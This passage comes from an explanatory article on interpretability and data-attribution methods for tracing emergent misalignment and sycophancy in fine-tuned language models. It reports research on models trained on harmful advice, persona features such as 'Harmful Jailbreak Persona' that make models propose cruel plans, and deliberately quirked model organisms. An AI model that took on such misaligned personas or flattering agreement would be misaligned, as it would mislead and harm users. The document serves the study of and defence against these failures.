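Every example here was harmful, so WildGuard could only rank them by degree, which is hard. When the researchers mixed the bad advice with an equal amount of good advice, WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, and better than EK-FAC did. Even so, removing the examples that EK-FAC ranked highest lowered misalignment slightly more than removing those that WildGuard ranked highest.

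Gradient similarity did nearly as well as EK-FAC, so the researchers used it to repeat the analysis on ten models from the Qwen and Llama families. All ten became misaligned, and in each case removing the most influential examples led to a lower rate of misalignment than removing the least influential. But the influence scores differed between models. For bad advice about cars, the correlation between two models' scores was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, and for careers and education it was sometimes negative. Scores from two seeds of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Filtering Olmo's data with another model's scores usually had a smaller effect than filtering it with Olmo's own. A list of influential examples is therefore mainly evidence about the model used to compute it.

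### Why the scores don't identify a property

An influence score estimates the effect of a whole example, not of any one property. When Paulo and colleagues removed the most influential fifth of the advice, they removed its wording, subject, tone and errors together. Their experiment shows that those examples mattered more than others, but not which of their properties mattered.

To find out which property of the advice was responsible, the researchers had a language model rate each piece for how wrong, harmful, subtle and overconfident it was, and how vulnerable the user seemed. Wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with influence. But selecting training data by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than selecting it by influence did, and the researchers concluded that they had no convincing hypothesis.

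Reading only the most influential examples can mislead. Four of the ten most influential pieces of career advice tell the user not to bother with courses or qualifications, but two of the ten least influential pieces give much the same advice. A difference of four to two could easily be due to chance, so it is weak evidence that contempt for education makes models misaligned.

Examples that influence a model's behaviour may not look relevant to it. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) studied how an 8-billion-parameter model completes facts, such as the country in which Carleton College is located. They compared their gradient-based method, TrackStar, with BM25, a standard keyword search. BM25 was better at finding passages that stated the fact, but TrackStar was better at finding passages that changed the model's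 prediction. The researchers measured a passage's effect by training the finished model on it for one more step and checking how much more probable the right answer became.

Many of the influential passages didn't state the fact. Some reinforced the kind of answer the model gives to such a question, and others made a common answer or an association with a name more likely. For example, a passage about a different American college might make the model more likely to answer "USA" to the question about Carleton. Influence and relevance aligned more closely in larger models and with more training, so the gap may be smaller in today's biggest models. One extra step at the end of training also only roughly approximates removing a passage from the original data.

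Chang and colleagues' results fit Nadkarni and colleagues' finding that models still learned many facts without the documents that named both halves.

### From examples to a property

Influence scores can still help to find the property responsible. The developer can begin by comparing the scores of examples that have it with those of examples that don't, but the two groups need to match in other ways. Suppose a dataset contains both flattering and plain answers, and 80% of the flattering ones are long while 80% of the plain ones are short. These are invented average influence scores for agreement with mistakes:

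| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Flattering | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Flattering answers average 0.76 overall and plain ones 0.24, a gap of 0.52. Among answers of the same length, the gap is only 0.1, so most of the apparent influence of flattery came from length.

In the invented case every answer is both long and flattering, so the developer would have to write the matches, by replacing the praise in each answer with neutral text of the same length. The influence formula then gives an estimate for each pair before any retraining:

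change in influence = −∇*f*(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ [∇L(rewritten answer, θ) − ∇L(original answer, θ)]

Luo and colleagues made this kind of comparison with a different behaviour. They kept the model, the measure of behaviour and the Hessian the same for both versions, because scores from different checkpoints aren't comparable. Because the model had already trained on the original answers but not on the rewritten ones, they repeated the comparison with a second method at checkpoints throughout training, and the rewritten answers still scored higher.

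The next step is to rewrite the influential examples and train again. Luo and colleagues studied whether models admit they can't answer questions that have no known answer or rest on a false premise. They calculated influence scores for 64,000 fine-tuning examples and selected the 1,600 predicted to encourage this behaviour most and the 1,600 predicted to discourage it most. They then tried deleting each set, doubling its weight, or keeping the requests and replacing the answers.

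Deleting examples and doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects in all four models, sometimes the opposite of what was predicted. This is discouraging, since influence functions are meant to predict the effects of those changes. Paulo and colleagues had more success with deletion, perhaps because they removed a much larger share of a narrow dataset in which every example taught something similar.

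Replacing the answers worked much better. In the largest model, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the share of unanswerable questions that it declined to answer changed as follows when the new answers were refusals:

| Answers replaced with refusals | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|
| None | 46.9% |
| 1,600 random examples | 50.2% |
| The 1,600 that should most encourage declining | 59.7% |
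| The 1,600 that should most discourage it | 63.3% |

The same number of refusals had a larger effect when they replaced the answers to influential examples, so the scores did pick out examples where a change mattered. But the experiment doesn't show which property of the original answers was responsible, because the researchers replaced whole answers with stock sentences, which changed length, subject, tone and accuracy together. Teaching a model to decline by adding refusals also doesn't show that it answered before because it had seen too few of them.

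The replacement can also have side effects. In a similar experiment on harmful requests, rewriting the examples that most encouraged refusal made the model safer on several tests. But the model also refused more harmless requests, and its score on a test of appropriate answers to such requests fell from 0.516 to 0.252.

To isolate praise, the developer would have to make a much smaller edit. They could take the 200 most influential of the 1,000 flattering answers, replace only the praise, and train again with several seeds. Two controls would help. In one, the developer replaces other sentences in the same 200 answers and leaves the praise alone, using the same model to do the rewriting. In the other, they replace the praise in 200 answers picked at random. The results might look like this:

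| Change to the training answers | Mistakes accepted |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Replace the praise in the 200 most influential | 28% |
| Replace other sentences in the same 200 | 39% |
| Replace the praise in 200 random answers | 36% |

Here the praise in the influential answers accounts for about 11 points (39% minus 28%), and rewriting in general accounts for only 1 point. The difference between 36% and 28% shows that the influence scores were useful, because praise mattered more in the answers with high scores.

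If replacing the praise had changed nothing, the praise in the other 800 answers might still have been enough to produce the behaviour, so the developer would have to replace it in all 1,000 before ruling out praise as the cause. Influence scores help most when rewriting everything would be too expensive, or when the developer has several candidate properties and needs to decide which to test first.

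### Using an internal direction as the target

The choice of *f* also affects which examples appear influential. Researchers often use the log-probability of one particular answer, which depends on more than the behaviour of interest. If the answer is "Yes, Sydney is the capital of Australia", the most influential examples may be about Australia rather than about agreeing with people.

Kowal and colleagues' method, Concept Influence, replaces the test answer with a direction in the model's activations. The measure of behaviour becomes

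*f*(θ) = **v** · **a**(*x*, θ)

where **a** is the list of activations at one layer when the model processes a test input *x*, and **v** is a direction that corresponds to a trait. The multiplication gives the position of the activations along that direction. The rest of the influence formula stays the same, so the score estimates how much a training example moved the model towards the trait. (Researchers can also use a single component of the network as the target, such as one of the attention heads that move information between tokens.)

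In one example, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge by recommending a black-market weapon, and also mentioned identity verification and freedom of speech. Ordinary influence functions linked the answer to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. When the target was an "evil" direction, the method found examples about conspiracy theories, criminality and historical oppression, and most of their influence came from the harmful half of the data.

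Kowal and colleagues also tested the method by filtering and retraining, on four datasets that were each half harmless and half bad. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and the "evil" trait, filtering with Concept Influence changed the trait more than filtering with ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. For sycophancy, Concept Influence again did better than influence functions, but a simpler method did best on two datasets. That method measures how far the activations lie along the trait's direction, and compares the result for the training answer with the result for the model's own answer to the same request.

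Concept Influence takes as long as an ordinary influence function, about 1,170 seconds for 1,000 examples. The simpler comparison took 142 seconds, and an even simpler method, which only measures how far along the direction each training answer lies, took 57 seconds. In a test on real conversations, the fastest method was used to select 5% of the data. Training a base model on that subset taught it to follow instructions as well as training on the full dataset did, and raised its "evil" score less (from about 0.5 to 0.8, compared with 2.3). But the method sometimes failed completely when the training data looked unlike the trait, as with mistakes in school mathematics.

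A direction can reflect any difference between the examples used to find it. If the developer finds a "sycophancy" direction by contrasting answers that contain both praise and agreement with answers that contain neither, training examples may score highly just because they contain praise. Contrasting answers that differ only in whether they accept or correct a mistake would avoid this.

Kowal and colleagues also grouped the training examples by content, which brings the method closer to identifying a property. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break a model's activations down into directions, called features, that each tend to respond to one recognisable kind of content. They added up the influence of all the examples in which a given feature was active, then removed whole groups and retrained. Removing groups with high Concept Influence rankings affected the "evil"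 trait more than removing groups chosen with ordinary influence functions. But examples that share a feature usually share other properties too, so a group about conspiracy theories might matter because of its subject or its confident tone. To find out which, the developer would still need to rewrite the examples to change one property while keeping the other.

### Choosing a method

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared several attribution methods on three tasks: choosing useful training data, finding toxic or biased examples, and tracing facts to the text that supports them. No method was best on all three, and simpler alternatives, such as using a language model as a classifier, sometimes matched or beat the attribution methods.

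If a developer already knows which property to look for and only some examples have it, a classifier may find them with less compute, which fits Paulo and colleagues' experience with WildGuard. Influence scores are more useful when every example has the suspected property, or when nobody knows what to look for.

A method's score also depends on how hard the test is. Chang and colleagues tested TRAK, an existing gradient-based method, on finding the sentence that states a fact. Its score was the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first correct sentence, so a method that always ranked a correct sentence first would score 1. TRAK scored 0.401 when the candidates included about 300 wrong sentences, and 0.001 when it had to search all 19.6 million sentences.

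Jiao and colleagues found a similar problem with bundled properties. They hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations and checked whether each method could find them. In a harder version, the harmless data also included safe answers to toxic requests. The methods did substantially worse, which suggests that in the easier version they had relied partly on the subject or style of the unsafe examples.

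The developer in the invented case could run a small check of the same kind before trusting any ranking. They could add 50 answers that accept a user's mistake and 50 that correct one to the training data, then score the examples for agreement. A good method should rank the first 50 near the top and the other 50 near the bottom. If both sets rank near the top, the method is probably detecting conversations about mistakes, regardless of what the model learns from them.

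## Finding the internal state that carries the effect

Influence scores connect training examples to behaviour, but they don't show what happens inside the model. In the invented case, flattery may affect behaviour mainly through one internal state, such as a direction that corresponds to pleasing the user. Researchers call such a state a mediator. If flattery and length work through different states, finding out which state changed helps to determine which of the two caused the behaviour.

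### What a mediator has to do

A claim that an internal state mediates the effect of a training property needs evidence for three things:

1. Training on the property changes the state, compared with a matched control.
2. Making the same change in a model without that training produces the behaviour.
3. Undoing the change in the trained model removes the behaviour.

*Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses the terms sufficiency and necessity for the last two.

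Suppose the developer finds a direction and measures how far along it the activations lie when users make mistakes. The average is 1.0 in the model trained on long, plain answers, which accepts 10% of mistakes, and 3.0 in the model trained on long, flattering answers, which accepts 40%. The developer then adds 2.0 in the first model, which raises its rate to 34%, and subtracts 2.0 in the second, which lowers its rate to 15%. By these invented figures, the state carries 24 or 25 points of the 30-point difference between the models, and the rest comes about in some other way.

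The two tests, adding a state and removing it, can also give different results. If flattery strengthens two states and either is enough to cause agreement, adding one to the plain model produces agreement, but removing one from the flattering model changes nothing. If agreement needs both states, removing one stops it, but adding one does nothing.

The first condition is easy to neglect. A model probably has many directions that would make it agreeable if somebody pushed its internal state far enough along them, whether or not training on flattery changed them. The matched control matters here too, since a comparison with the model before fine-tuning would also pick out states that changed because the answers were long. The developer could check which property the state changes with by using models trained on all four combinations of length and tone.

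### Features and model diffing

To find a direction by contrasting two sets of conversations, a researcher has to know what to look for. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Kowal and colleagues used to group training examples, supplies a long list of candidates instead. It learns to rebuild a model's activations as a sum:

activations ≈ constant + *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + …

Each **d** is the fixed direction of one feature, and each *f* measures how active that feature is at the current token. Only a few features can be active at once, so each direction has to account for something that recurs in text. The autoencoder in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* had 2.1 million features for the middle layer of GPT-4o, with 64 active at any token. The features have no names, so researchers or a language model read the text that activates a feature most and write a label,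 such as "sarcastic advice". These labels may be wrong or incomplete.

To steer with a feature, a researcher adds a multiple of its direction:

new activations = activations + α**d**

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it. (Researchers can also steer a model while it is training, to change what it learns.)

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) defines model diffing as comparing the internal representations of two models to understand how they differ. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* uses it to study emergent misalignment. The paper runs GPT-4o on 44 questions before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and ranks the features by how much their average activation rose. It then steers with the top 1,000 and keeps ten that made the original model misaligned when strengthened and the fine-tuned models less misaligned when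 weakened. The best of these, labelled "toxic persona", responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters.

The same feature helped to separate two causes of similar behaviour. It was hardly active in models that had become mildly misaligned after training on human-written answers. When the researchers excluded models that gave too many incoherent answers, the misalignment rate was below 1% for every human-written dataset. They concluded that the mild misalignment was probably a different effect from emergent misalignment, which they could not have worked out from the misalignment rate alone.

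An autoencoder trained on the base model can show that a feature became more active, but it may miss one that fine-tuning created. A crosscoder learns a pair of directions for each concept, one for each model, so it can flag concepts that only the fine-tuned model has. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) reports that some of these flags are false, because the base model may represent the same concept with a different combination of features. If steering the base model with the supposedly new direction makes it respond as the fine-tuned model does, the concept may not be new.

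### Copying activations between models

In activation patching, a researcher runs two models on the same input, copies activations from one into the other, and lets the second model finish its answer. This doesn't require a list of features.

Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, studied a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had become misaligned after training on bad medical advice. They patched the model by replacing its activations at one layer with the original model's, for every token of the question and the answer. Without patching, 35% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. Patching lowered the rate to 19% at layer 8, 4% at layer 10, and between 0% and 3% from layer 12 onwards. Random noise as large as the difference between the two models' activations left the rate between 23% and 39% at every layer, so merely disturbing the activations doesn't explain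 the improvement.

This satisfies the third condition, but only coarsely. A patch at layer 12 undoes everything that fine-tuning did to the first 12 of the model's 28 layers. The result shows that the other 16 layers can't restore the misalignment by themselves, but not that the first 12 contain all of it. Sharma and Trivedi therefore also patched in the other direction, and the original model became misaligned only when the copied activations had passed through most of the fine-tuned layers.

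Patching also partly separated general misalignment from bad medical advice. In a 14-billion-parameter version, a patch at layer 20 cut general misalignment from 35.6% to 5.0%. The patched model's medical advice scored 58 out of 100, compared with 82 for the original model, so some of the bad advice remained after most of the general misalignment had gone. This separation occurred only in a narrow range of layers.

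### Steering with persona features

The most detailed test of mediation for emergent misalignment comes from Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and trained controls on good advice in the same fields. The harmful versions gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, and the controls did so at most 0.42% of the time. They compared features between the harmful and control versions so that changes caused only by the subject should mostly cancel out.

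For each field, they listed the 200 features that had risen most. They then picked about 30 per model whose labels suggested a relevant concept, such as manipulation, sarcasm or jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to break its rules). They steered aligned models with each feature at several strengths and recorded the highest misalignment rate among the strengths that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent.

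| Model | Features tried | Features that caused misalignment | Highest rate from steering | Highest rate from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62% | 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 25% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16% | 27% |

The 62% came from adding a single feature, "Harmful Jailbreak Persona", which made Gemma 3 propose cruel plans in the voice of a self-proclaimed harmful assistant. The researchers chose the strength that produced the most misalignment, and fine-tuning may have raised the feature much less. The feature may therefore account for only part of the 35% from fine-tuning, even though 62% is well above that. To estimate its share, they would have to add only as much of the feature as fine-tuning did.

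To test whether any strong push along a feature that had changed would make the models misaligned, the researchers steered three of the models (all but Gemma 3) with 50 random features each, drawn from the same lists of 200. With the random features, the highest rates of misalignment averaged 0.06% for Gemma 2, 0.06% for Llama and 0.20% for Qwen. With the hand-picked features, they averaged 4.63%, 2.22% and 3.28%. Even the hand-picked averages are low because four in five of those features didn't cause misalignment. So a feature can change a great deal in training without being able to cause the behaviour.

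This control doesn't show that fine-tuning worked through the hand-picked features. The researchers picked them because their labels sounded harmful, and such features might cause misalignment whether or not training had changed them. Gemma 3's "Lethal Force Advocacy" feature ranked 200th among those that legal training raised and 4,063rd for medical training, while security training lowered it. Steering with it still produced a misalignment rate of 12.5%. The feature can cause misalignment, but security training can't have done so by raising it. A fuller control would steer with harmful-sounding features that fine-tuning hadn't changed.

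Nor did the size of a feature's shift predict its effect. "Sarcastic Praise" in Gemma 2 ranked fourth or fifth in all three fields, but steering with it produced a rate of only about 10%. Harmful Jailbreak Persona ranked between 87th and 120th. A feature's contribution depends on how much it changed and on how sensitive the behaviour is to it:

change in behaviour ≈ change in feature × sensitivity

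Ranking features by how much they shift ignores how much effect each unit of shift has. A feature that rises by 5 units and adds 0.1 percentage points per unit contributes half a point, while one that rises by 1 unit and adds 8 points per unit contributes 8. Ranking by shift may still help narrow the search, because the researchers compared only features that had shifted a lot in at least one field, leaving out more than 100,000 others in each model.

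For the third condition, Vetter and colleagues subtracted features from the misaligned models. These are some of the results for Gemma 3:

| Feature | Rate when added to an aligned model | Medical model, feature subtracted | Legal model, feature subtracted | Security model, feature subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.0% | 25.4% | 27.1% |
| Harmful Jailbreak Persona | 62.1% | 5.4% | 16.3% | 6.3% |
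| AI Colonization Briefing | 4.4% | 4.2% | 8.8% | 7.1% |
| Lethal Force Advocacy | 12.5% | 23.3% | 22.1% | 21.3% |

Adding the colonisation feature alone caused almost no misalignment, but subtracting it removed most of the misalignment in all three models, as one would expect if the behaviour needs this state in combination with others. Adding the Lethal Force Advocacy feature did cause misalignment, but subtracting it removed little, as one would expect if the trained models mostly relied on something else. In Gemma 2, adding either of two features produced a misalignment rate of about 35%. Subtracting one of them brought the rate below 1% in every field, while subtracting the other left it between 10% and 15%.

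Successful suppression can also mislead, because a strong push towards harmless answers may hide misalignment whatever caused it. Adding the "Polite uncertainty markers" feature to the medical version of Gemma 2 cut its misalignment rate from 27.5% to 1.25%. Fine-tuning had lowered this feature, so adding it back undoes part of the change, but the researchers again chose the strength that worked best. A stricter test would set the feature to exactly the value it has in the control model on the same question.

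### From features to training documents

If these features existed before fine-tuning, the models must have learned them in pretraining. Vetter and colleagues looked for the kind of text that might have produced them. The pretraining data of their four models isn't public, so they used a million web documents from the data for Olmo 3 as a substitute. For 23 features that had caused misalignment, they ranked the documents by how strongly each activated the feature. The top documents included descriptions of villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and mocking opinion pieces on many subjects.

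The documents that activate a feature most strongly may not be the ones that formed it. The model could have learned the feature entirely from other text, just as someone who learned what a villain is from fairy tales will recognise one in a crime novel. A feature may also have formed from millions of documents that each activate it weakly, which a list of the top thousand would miss. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that their attribution is correlational. They couldn't afford the direct test, which would be to add or remove such documents during pretraining and see whether the feature still forms.

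When each model was fine-tuned on the 1,000 documents that most activated one of its features, that feature became more active in 21 of 23 cases. But the models didn't become reliably misaligned, and their answers often read like web pages.

For three of the features, the researchers also turned documents into training examples in two ways. In one, a model wrote a question to go with each document, and another removed web clutter while keeping the human-written content and tone. In the other, GPT-4o-mini used the document only as inspiration for a new question and answer. They repeated both with random documents. These are the misalignment rates for Gemma 3 after training on 1,000 examples at the higher of two step sizes, with the share of incoherent answers in brackets:

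| | Random documents | Documents that activate the jailbreak feature |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written text | 1.67% (37%) | 4.58% (32%) |
| Model-written pairs | 3.96% (9%) | 10.42% (10%) |

With model-written pairs, the choice of documents made a difference of about 6.5 percentage points. The pairs also worked across models, with Gemma 2 reaching 10.83% after training on pairs based on documents for Gemma 3's feature. GPT-4o-mini wrote the pairs, so the effect probably depends on what they say. Subliminal learning, by contrast, mostly requires a shared base model.

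The comparison between human-written and model-written text is less clear, because an incoherent answer can't count as misaligned. Among coherent answers, the rates in the right-hand column are about 6.7% for human-written text and 11.5% for model-written text, a smaller gap than among all answers. The human-written text may have had some effect that the incoherence hid. Or the incoherence may have produced odd answers that the judge scored as misaligned, as seems to have happened with human-written data in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*.

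The comparison with random documents also varies more than one property. To build the first set, the researchers started with the 50,000 documents that most activated the feature, had language models score them for harmful content and quality, and kept the 1,000 highest-scoring pairs. The random documents didn't go through this selection, so the difference between 10.42% and 3.96% could come from the harmful content alone. A better control would use documents that score equally high for harm but barely activate the feature.

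Each condition also had only one training run. Pooled across two models and two step sizes, the misalignment rate was 5.2% for the selected documents and 2.3% for random ones. The rate was higher for the selected documents in all four comparisons, but only one difference was statistically significant by itself.

Vetter and colleagues leave open whether the model-written pairs worked because of their format or their phrasing. The human-written examples also had questions, but the text that followed each one was a web document rather than a reply. They suggest testing replies that people have written from the same content. If these cause misalignment, the format mattered, and if they don't, something about model-written phrasing probably did. They also speculate that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant's role rather than creating a new one.

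### When steering takes a different route

Steering may produce a behaviour through a different mechanism than training did. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats successful steering as evidence of causal influence but not as an explanation of the mechanism, because a single intervention can affect several features at once. Joshi and colleagues similarly call a steering direction a control handle, which need not be a variable the model itself uses.

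Adding different directions to a model's activations can change its behaviour in the same way. Suppose a behaviour depends only on the sum of the first two of three activations. Adding (1, 1, 0), (2, 0, 0) or (1, 1, 5) then has the same effect. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that real models have infinitely many equivalent directions at any single layer, so we can't tell from behaviour alone which one training changed.

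Steering that works only at an unnatural strength may be producing the behaviour by a different route from the model's usual one. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) gave a Llama model examples of English-to-Spanish translation, either correctly paired or shuffled. They found a direction that, added at one layer, restored correct translation despite the shuffled examples, and did the same for changing verbs to the past tense in a Qwen model. The added directions were 26 and 77 times as large as the usual difference between each model's activations in the two conditions. At that size, the directions produced 82% and 54% of the effect of copying in the activations from the correctly paired examples at that layer and every later one. At the size of the usual difference, they produced less than 2%, as did copying in those activations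 at that layer alone.

A claim about training can be checked in the same way by steering by the amount that training added and by patching in the trained model's own activations. Steering by the same amount in unrelated directions should have less effect, but in the Qwen model, a direction made for a different task worked at least as well as the intended one. If steering by the amount that training added doesn't produce the behaviour, there could still be a mediator, because training may have spread the change over several layers.

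Shih and colleagues also describe an edit that clearly changed a state the model uses. They trained a model to track a hidden value through a series of moves, then changed that value inside the model without changing the text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the altered value 80% and 91% of the time, and a different move led to a different result. The developer could test a direction for agreement in the same way. Strengthening it should make the model agree with one user who says Sydney and another who says Melbourne. If the model answers "Sydney" to both, the direction promotes a particular word rather than agreement.

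### More than one set of mediators

Even with natural activations, the components that carry an effect may not be the only ones that could carry it. Asiaee (2026), in *Specialist Mediators*, fine-tuned a small Pythia model on three kinds of question and patched the fine-tuned model's activations into the base model, one component at a time. The 408 components were attention heads and the blocks that process each token separately. Patching the best five together recovered 93% of the improvement on multiple-choice questions and slightly over 100% on biomedical questions. On mathematics, even sixteen recovered only 69%.

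Asiaee defines a set of mediators by the effect of patching it, and notes that the set "need not be unique". Two researchers could therefore name different components for the same behaviour and both be right. The separate effects of such components can add up to more than the total effect. Suppose fine-tuning changes component A, which passes the change to component B, which determines the answer. Patching either A or B alone raises the score by 10 points, but so does patching both. Researchers should therefore test the components of a set together. They can also patch everything outside the set to see whether the behaviour appears when the set itself is left unpatched.

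Asiaee's results also confirm that the components whose activations change most may not be the ones that carry the effect. In a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, patching the three most effective components recovered 76% of the improvement on biomedical questions. Patching the three whose activations had changed most made the model worse than before, by 80% of that improvement.

The components may also mediate something other than what the score is meant to measure. The score was the probability of the correct answer followed by a marker that ends the text. In the smaller model, that marker alone accounted for 89% of the improvement on multiple-choice questions and at least 60% on biomedical ones. After fine-tuning, the model answered "yes" to 99.7% of the biomedical questions. The five components may therefore have carried a habit of answering briefly and stopping, and little medical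 knowledge. Similarly, a component that mediates a "sycophancy score" might mediate only praise.

### How the test model was made

Researchers often test interpretability tools on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known quirk. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, found that the results depend heavily on how the models were trained to have the quirk. They built 61 small models, each with one of three quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines when discussing the military. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

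One of their tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On average, it led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time, but only 10.8% of the time for models that had learned the quirk within a realistic version of their original preference training. The researchers also trained new models on the outputs of the first ones, using a different base model to avoid subliminal learning. The new models showed their quirks about as often as the first ones, but the oracle led to the right quirk in them only 16.3% of the time.

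The submarine quirk became easier or harder to find when the researchers changed how they generated its data, even with the same training method. Changing only the order of the data made little difference, though they tested this on just one quirk. Sparse autoencoders gave so little useful signal on these models that the researchers left them out of the main results.

All of Vetter and colleagues' misaligned models came from short fine-tuning on narrow data, which may leave unusually clear traces. The same features might be harder to find in a model that became misaligned during ordinary post-training. Such a model may still have a mediating state even if a tool fails to detect it.

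Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models made in several ways. The developer in the invented case could train a few models to agree with mistakes, some of them by mixing a small share of flattering answers into ordinary post-training data. If the tool finds the responsible state in most of these models but not in the real one, that is some evidence that the real model works differently. If the tool misses the state in most of them, failing to find it in the real model is very little evidence of a difference.

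## Blocking or changing the internal state during training

Steering a finished model can show that an internal state is able to produce a behaviour, but not that training produced the behaviour by changing that state. To test whether a property of training caused the behaviour through that state, a researcher can keep the training data the same, stop the state from changing during training, and see whether the behaviour still develops. Suppose training on flattering answers normally makes a model agree with mistakes, but no longer does so when the developer prevents changes along an internal direction for pleasing the user. Those changes were then necessary for the flattering answers to have their effect.

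Studying only finished models can also mislead because a state's role may change during training. Naomi Saphra has argued that a structure in a finished model may be left over from an earlier stage of learning and no longer have a role. Removing it then would not change the behaviour, even if the model could not have learned the behaviour without it.

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Angelica Chen, Saphra and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind on models that fill in missing words. These models normally develop attention heads that link words by their grammatical relations. When the researchers penalised this pattern during training, the models became worse at grammar. But when they applied the penalty only briefly, the finished models were better than usual. The effect of blocking a state can therefore depend on when researchers block it and for how long.

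### Which examples build an induction head?

An induction head is an attention head that helps a model repeat sequences from earlier in the same text. If a story has mentioned "Inspector Okafor" and the word "Inspector" comes up again, the head makes "Okafor" more likely to come next.

Researchers already had some idea of which data encourage models to use earlier text in this way. In 2022, Chan and colleagues found that small models learned to use earlier examples in a sequence when the training data were bursty, meaning that an item that had just appeared was likely to appear again soon. That study varied a property of a whole artificial dataset. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, instead looked for the individual examples in ordinary training text that build a particular head. They used the standard influence function, restricted to the weights of one component:

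influence of *z* on the component = −∇ₛ*f*(θ)ᵀ Hₛ⁻¹ ∇ₛL(*z*, θ)

The subscript *s* means that only this component's weights count. For an induction head, *f* measures how much the head's output raises the score of the correct next token in a repeated sequence of random tokens. Random tokens make a good test because only the repetition helps predict them.

The restriction reduces the computation needed but leaves out indirect effects. An induction head may depend on a previous-token head, which is in an earlier layer and attends to the token just before the current one. A training example that strengthens the previous-token head could help the induction head form, and the formula would not include that effect.

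The researchers tested their scores on four Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters. They scored every example from the stretch of training in which the induction head formed, about a million examples for the smallest model. They then reran that stretch with the original settings, data order and seed. In some runs they ignored the gradients from the highest-scoring examples, at most 10% of the total, and in others they repeated those examples. Induction heads formed more slowly when the examples were ignored and faster when they were repeated. Ignoring or repeating random examples made hardly any difference.

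Both kinds of run eventually reached similar levels, so the selected examples affected when the heads formed more than whether they did. In the smallest model, the head's score kept rising even when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the examples during part of the run. They conclude that the heads result from the training data as a whole, and that the high-scoring examples only make them form faster.

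The conclusion therefore depends on when the models are compared. Halfway through training, the head might seem to need those examples, but by the end the examples might seem to have had no effect. The heads may also still need some repetitive text to form. The top tenth of examples accounted for at most about half of the total influence, so plenty of similar text remained. Testing this would require removing repetition from the whole dataset.

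Many of the top examples were highly repetitive, including computer files, mathematical markup, tables and strings of meaningless characters. To test whether this structure, rather than the content, mattered, Chen and colleagues had a language model describe the patterns in 2,000 of the top examples and write programs that generate new text with the same patterns. Adding this text raised the induction score in all four models by about 10% to 16%, for example from 0.432 to 0.485 in the smallest.

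Repeated short phrases don't fully explain the effect. Adding other examples, matched for subject area and for repeated pairs and triples of tokens, had a weaker effect than adding the high-scoring ones. A further control would be to shuffle the generated text, which would keep its tokens but break up the longer patterns.

### Did the heads improve in-context learning?

In-context learning is a model's ability to use the earlier part of a text to better predict the later part. Chen and colleagues measured it as the loss at the 500th token minus the average loss over the first 50, so a more negative score means that the model makes better use of the context. In-context learning got worse when they slowed the formation of induction heads and improved when they sped it up. They call this direct causal evidence that the heads support in-context learning, though they accept that hidden confounders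 remain possible.

The experiment shows that the selected examples affected both the heads and in-context learning. But it changed the data rather than the heads, so the examples could have improved in-context learning through another mechanism. Repetitive text encourages every mechanism by which a model can use earlier text, and induction heads are only one of these.

Statisticians call a variable used like this an instrument. If repeating the examples raises the heads' score by 0.1 and improves in-context learning by 0.2, one can attribute an improvement of 0.2 to each 0.1 increase in the score. This is valid only if repeating the examples affects in-context learning solely through the heads. If half of the improvement came about in some other way, the estimate would be twice the heads' true effect.

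Some evidence supports the researchers' interpretation. In the smallest model, the selected examples scored about ten times higher for induction heads than for most other heads. Chen and colleagues also cite Crosbie and Shutova, who found that disabling induction heads in finished models made the models worse at learning from a few examples in the prompt. The heads probably contribute, but the researchers' own experiment can't establish how much of the change went through them. One head's score also isn't always a good summary, because changing the data in the largest model weakened some heads and strengthened others, which suggests that one head can take over another's role.

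In a better test, researchers would train models with and without the repeated examples, in each case both normally and with the output of every induction head set to zero throughout training. If repeating the examples improves in-context learning only when the heads are active, the repetition works through the heads. If it helps just as much when they are blocked, it works in some other way.

### Removing a direction or adding it

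Two methods from 2025 control a chosen internal state during fine-tuning. Casademunt and colleagues' concept ablation fine-tuning removes a direction from the model's activations at every training step. For a direction **d** of length 1,

new activations = activations − (activations · **d**) **d**

If the activations are (3, 4) and **d** is (1, 0), removing the component along **d** leaves (0, 4). The model can't use this direction to lower its loss, so it has to fit the training data in some other way.

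Preventative steering, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in their work on persona vectors, instead adds the direction for an unwanted trait during training and stops adding it afterwards. This is meant to keep the model from learning the trait. It relies on the same idea as inoculation prompting, with the added direction taking the place of the prompt.

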